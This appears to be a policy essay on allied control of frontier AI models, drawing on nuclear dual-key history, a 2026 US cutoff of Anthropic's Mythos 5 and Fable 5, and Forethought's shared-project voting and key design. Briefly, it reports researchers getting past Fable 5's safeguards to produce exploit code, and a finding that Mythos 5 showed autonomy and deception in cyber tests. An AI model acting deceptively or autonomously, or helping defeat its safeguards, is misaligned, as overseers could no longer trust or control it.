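American officials have cited the permissive action link as a model for cooperation on AI safety. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the United States needed to work with its competitors to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that each side would want the other to use. Klyman and Piliero, who quote him, say that the United States shared the original technology with the Soviet Union. This is a precedent for helping a rival lock its own weapons, but it offers little guidance on joint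 control, because the two governments shared no weapon and neither gained a veto over the other.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarizes the study, complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A government can explain the idea of a coded lock in a conversation, but explaining how to secure a cluster of advanced chips could reveal much about how it builds and runs its best models.

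RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that the United States could advance Chinese AI while trying to make it safer. It suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. Allies have more reason to trust each other than rivals do, but they could not build a shared lock without discussing technical matters in detail.

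### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Critics think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for one to guide policy on the other. Klyman and Piliero accept that both depend on scarce physical inputs, but they see few other important similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can try to distinguish peaceful from military work. AI doesn't allow that distinction, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Many companies also build models, and free models are often only one generation behind the best.

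Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into rules of behaviour than into locks. They cite, for example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships without limiting the ships themselves. Governments could similarly agree to limit their use of AI in influence operations, or to notify each other before large training runs. A partner would not need to hold any part of the model, but the agreement would give it no way to stop a violation.

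Their objection is decisive for models that anyone can download, because nobody has custody of them, but it is weaker for a model whose weights have never left a few guarded data centres. Sealed hardware is meant to tie such a model to physical objects that governments can count and inspect, though it is not yet clear whether anyone can build it well enough.

Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that most of its uses do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and warnings about policies that failed or would not transfer to AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control.

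This is a sensible defence, but it sets a low bar, since even a comparison that fails counts as a useful lesson. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or making recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some sceptics. The third use could also do harm. A proposal for "two keys" to an AI model may win support because it sounds like something that has already worked for NATO, although most countries that hosted the bombs never had a second key.

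Hatz and the critics agree that controlling hardware has limits. Hatz's review reports that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that software is nearly impossible to contain once it is released.

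## Proposals for joint control of AI, and the access allies have now

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and lifted the ban 18 days later. It needed no ally's consent to do either, although European governments badly wanted one of the models to help defend their computer networks. Several proposals would give allies a share of control over such models, and the ban is a useful test of what each would change.

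### The June 2026 cutoff

Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos models from the public because they are exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. In April it gave about 50 organizations an early version, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

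| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it meant for foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing, using Mythos Preview | New partners can join once they meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners | Anyone can use Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign use of either model | Nobody can use either |
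| 26 June | The department exempts a list of approved organizations from the Mythos 5 rule | Foreign employees of those organizations can use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | Fable 5 returns the next day; foreign partners still wait for Mythos 5 |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has Mythos 5 | ENISA begins testing it |

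The US government's order to suspend access covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for British users.

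Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters saw a copy, in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, expressed a general fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick did not explain what had alerted him to the danger, so the two accounts are compatible.

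Amazon researchers raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk, though Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

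Fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain a ban that also applies to citizens of allies such as Belgium. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for the whole world. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export.

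Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, since a foreign company could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because American rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department dropped the controls.

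Washington's ban may have delayed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, but it did not take away a tool that the agency was already using. Accounts often say that the ban took the model away from both ENISA and NATO. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, for example, write in *Access is Not Safety* that both organizations got Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. But Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, and its 2 June announcement concerned Mythos Preview and named neither organization. The day before that announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported only that ENISA was about to get access. The EU was still asking for Mythos on 1 July. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after the promise, and by then there was a version 5.1 that it could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*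 (2026).

NATO's case is less certain. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that NATO had access in early June. If NATO was using Mythos Preview by then, the ban probably did not affect it, because Anthropic kept its other models running. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's list of countries in the expanded programme. The list includes Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, the four countries whose air forces would deliver American nuclear bombs.

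### Which government could refuse

While the controls were in force, a foreigner needed the consent of both Anthropic and the US government to use Mythos 5, so two parties held a veto, but both were American.

Removing one veto did not by itself give the Europeans access. From 30 June no published order kept Mythos 5 from ENISA, but the agency waited another ten weeks. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, while Anthropic had said that it was coordinating with Washington before admitting more foreign partners. Outsiders cannot tell whether the negotiations or the coordination with Washington caused the delay.

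ENISA could refuse only its own use of Mythos, and every other user would carry on as before, whereas a Belgian refusal to fly would ground the mission from Kleine Brogel. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. No European government had a way to prevent this. Even at Aviano, Italy could try to block the runway, but the weights of leading American models typically stay on servers in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, so an ally has nothing on its territory to obstruct.

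The American government can use its veto quickly and with little internal debate. A Commerce Department under-secretary told Congress that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). But the order cut off Americans too, and within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to reverse it.

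The letter of 26 June was more precise, exempting organizations on an attached list that Lutnick could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A government that can leave an ally off a list without interrupting service to any American company will find it much easier to refuse that ally again. The department kept the power to refuse allies after it dropped the controls. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

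A second supplier gives the allies limited protection. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the EU had access on 1 July to GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. This access would help if Anthropic raised its prices or refused a customer, but it would not protect the allies from the US government, which had also made OpenAI limit the release of a new model to approved partners.

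The allies also have no agreed forum for raising objections. NATO leaders met in Ankara a week after the ban ended, but an official expected AI to get only a brief mention in their statement. A former head of NATO cyber policy explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they don't agree on. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they lead to cutoffs. It would resemble the Nuclear Planning Group of 1966, which let allies express their views but did not change who held the weapons. The working group is the cheapest of the proposals and probably the easiest to set up, but Washington could still cut off access again.

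### Plans for a single shared project

More ambitious proposals would have several states build the most advanced AI together. An early example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on such development everywhere else.

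A monopoly of this kind would overcome Wohlstetter's objection to NATO's proposed nuclear fleet, that a veto over some weapons does not restrain a government that has others. If the consortium's model were the only one, a state with a veto over it could prevent its use. But the monopoly would depend on the moratorium, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether governments could be brought to agree to one.

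Haydn Belfield (2025) proposed an allied version in a paper on four institutions for governing advanced AI. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership between governments and companies. Other states could import advanced chips only if they regulated AI to a certified standard. The promise of chips gives governments a reason to join, which MAGIC lacks. But the United States would lead the partnership, and an ally would need to know what it could do if it disagreed.

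### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan of January 2026 is much more specific about this. It is named after Intelsat, the organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's chip industry depends on them. Of NATO's nuclear hosts, Germany and the Netherlands would be founders, while Belgium, Italy and Turkey could buy in later.

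The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The founders would share custody of the encrypted weights and the data centres. Members would agree to ban the training of comparable models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but respected the ban would get cheap, restricted access and a share of the equity.

Voting power would be based on investment. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members. These could include companies, but only countries could vote.

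Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so the United States could veto these too. Forethought classes decisions as major if they concern what goals and values to give the AI, whether to deploy it or whether to release its weights.

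To get from 52% to two-thirds, it would also need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other founders have only 15 between them. If they held equal shares of just under 1.9 points each and no later member voted with them, a proposal that one founder refused to support would get 65.1% and fail. A single founder such as New Zealand could therefore block the deployment of the most powerful AI in the world.

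The treaty would need careful rules for the companies' shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It would then pass the two-thirds test alone, leaving only the requirement for six founders as a check. Forethought puts the American share of the votes at 52%, so it presumably does not intend this.

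### When the vote and the lock disagree

Decrypting the weights would also take six of the nine founders, if engineers can build such a lock. Each founder would count equally toward the six, even though their votes would be weighted by investment. The table is based on equal shares for the eight smaller founders.

| Who agrees | Ordinary decision | Major decision | Can they decrypt the weights? |
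|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Passes | Fails | No |
| The United States and four other founders | Passes | Fails | No |
| The United States and five other founders | Passes | Fails, with 61% of the votes | Yes |
| All nine founders | Passes | Passes, with 67% | Yes |
| Six founders without the United States | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Every member except the United States | Fails, with 48% | Fails | Yes |

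Any group that could win a major vote would have enough keys to carry it out, but a group could have enough keys without being able to win the vote. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States, and each of them could unlock a model that Washington had voted to keep locked.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model is dangerous, and the United States votes against deploying it. Six other founders are under a severe cyberattack and want to use it at once. They lose the vote but combine their keys to decrypt the weights, and they can run the model in data centres on their own territory. The United States could try its shutdown switch, but that would work only if the signal got through, and it would be useless once the six had copied the decrypted weights to other computers.

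The United States would then have what Italy accepted in 1962, a written right to refuse but no lock of its own to enforce it. American officials of that period would probably have recognized the problem, since they insisted on a veto over firing the Multilateral Force.

The plan could also go wrong in the other direction, because the United States and five other founders could unlock a model with only 61% of the votes for deploying it. The United States might not even need their support for the next model. Forethought's examples of major decisions do not include starting a new training run. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could order one with its own votes, and the company training the model, quite possibly an American one, would have readable weights until someone encrypted them.

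Forethought wants the lock mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. The six-of-nine lock would work as long as the model is encrypted when the seizure happens. But a model in daily use is decrypted in the data centres that run it, and half of those are in the United States. The lock would also need sealed hardware to protect more than the stored copy.

The designers could easily make the lock match the American veto. They could split the key into two parts, both needed to open the lock, then give one part to the United States and divide the other among the eight remaining founders so that any five of them could recover that part.

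This would make it harder for the allies to get a justified use approved. The illustrative figures used earlier for nuclear strikes put the chance of consent at 0.9 for a justified use and 0.1 for an unjustified one. With those figures, a justified use goes ahead 99.2% of the time under the six-of-nine rule, but only 89.5% of the time if the United States must be one of the six. The chance of an unjustified use also falls, but only from about 6 in 100,000 to about 4 in 100,000. An ally that fears abandonment should therefore prefer Forethought's lock to one that matches the vote, while an American president would have an obvious reason to refuse Forethought's.

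### Why a leader would accept limits

The United States can already decide who uses the leading models, so it has no obvious reason to share control of them with other governments. Forethought suggests several reasons it might. Its partners would share the cost, which matters if the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, as current trends suggest. They would also contribute skilled people and give the project priority access to chips. Some American researchers might be more willing to work for a project that no single government controlled.

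Forethought also lists threats the partners could make. They could stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". The most extreme threats it mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. It accepts that many of these are far from anything governments would do today, but argues that leaders would see them differently if they believed another country was about to build AGI and leave them powerless. However, it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, in which case the argument would have to rely more on sharing the cost.

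The inducements look weaker after the events of June. President Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and a government that believes this has little reason to give its allies nearly half of the votes and most of the keys in return for their help.

The allies have more leverage through the chip industry. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible system of export controls on advanced AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. This gives them more to bargain with than an air base gives a nuclear host, since the president can use other bases but cannot easily replace the Dutch lithography industry. But this leverage works slowly, whereas Washington turned off Fable 5 in an afternoon. If the Dutch stopped exporting lithography machines, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and it might be years before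 Washington felt the shortage.

Another objection is that joint control would cause delay. Forethought concedes that several governments would be more bureaucratic than one, and that the project might fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let an AI take control. It replies that pooling resources would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which could give the project a bigger lead and so more time to slow down when it needed to. It adds that most decisions would need only a simple majority. But that rule speeds up decisions by letting the United States ignore everyone else, so it would not reduce delay in the decisions where the allies would have a real say.

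More members would also give spies more places to steal the weights from. To limit this risk, Forethought relies on encryption and on the five English-speaking founders' long experience of keeping each other's secrets, though the other four founders are outside that arrangement. It expects a government project to be more secure than private companies, which is plausible but hard to test because the project does not exist.

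Forethought would offer AI companies contracts, much larger training runs and the chance to buy shares if they gave up training frontier models of their own. In June Anthropic obeyed an order within hours despite thinking it unjustified, which suggests that a determined American government could impose a lot on the industry, at least until a court stopped it. Persuading that government to use its power for the benefit of Germany and Japan would be harder.

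Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. It also worries that a single project would concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with well-regulated private companies. It published the plan anyway because a crisis might suddenly make such a project possible, and governments would then need a draft to debate.

### A partnership without the United States

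Other researchers would leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues for a joint project by mid-sized economies. Hatz, of Uppsala University, and Andersson Lipcsey make the same case for Sweden, their own country. They argue that without such a project, Sweden has to choose between depending on foreign AI, which its owners can restrict, and using less AI, which could leave Sweden poorer and militarily weak.

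The members would pool their chips, electricity, data and researchers to train their own models. Sweden could offer low-carbon power, for example, and others more computing capacity. The partnership would hold the weights itself, so the US government could not have a company in San Francisco switch the models off. A few countries would start by sharing the costs and the main decisions, and others would join as the institutions matured. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do not propose a voting rule, so it is unclear whether each member could stop the others from using a model.

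Until recently such a project would have needed one very large data centre, and no site in Europe has the power supply for it. Distributed training spreads a single training run over data centres in different places, so each member could contribute those it already has. But nobody has shown that the newest methods work for the very largest models, and the members' combined computing capacity would still be small. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing capacity as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. The partnership would also have to buy its chips from outside, so Washington could slow its growth by restricting sales.

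Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also want a European model because of safety concerns that guaranteed access would not address. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had behaved alarmingly during cyber tests, with clearer signs of autonomy and deception than the institute had seen before in the real world. A government that only uses a model has no influence over how the developer trains it or what behaviour the training rewards. Members of a partnership would have that influence, though they might not use it well, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a multinational project would not automatically be safer.

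### AI latency

An ally could also prepare to build a substitute without building it. Nuclear specialists use the word latency for a state's capacity to make a bomb quickly if it decides to. West Germany had some in the 1960s, which made Washington and Moscow take its wishes seriously. AI latency would mean having enough chips, electricity, data and experienced engineers to replace a foreign model soon after losing access to it.

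Europe has begun to build some of its own AI and data systems for defence and security. The French company Mistral trains its own models and has allied with the defence firm Helsing to develop military AI. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier for analysing large amounts of data. The German Marshall Fund expects European governments to move their national security data to home-grown systems gradually, while businesses keep using American ones.

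Latency would not have helped much during the ban, because nobody can train a leading model in 18 days, and a hospital or power company under attack cannot wait months. For a short interruption, an ally needs a weaker model already installed on its own computers, which might be good enough for many purposes. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. An ally might hesitate to rely on Chinese software for its defence, but no foreign government can turn off a model if the ally has a copy of the weights and the chips to run them.

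Latency is more useful in bargaining. If Washington knew that the Europeans could replace an American model within six months, it would expect a long cutoff to lose American companies their customers and achieve little. The Europeans would have this leverage even without a vote or a key. But it would not stop the United States from using its own models in ways they opposed.

Latency is also hard to reconcile with a shared monopoly such as Forethought's. A member that kept its own chips and engineers ready could leave the project if its partners ignored it, so they would have reason to listen even if its vote were small. But the other members would have to trust that it was not already training a model in secret, and the United States, with the most chips and engineers, could always leave first.
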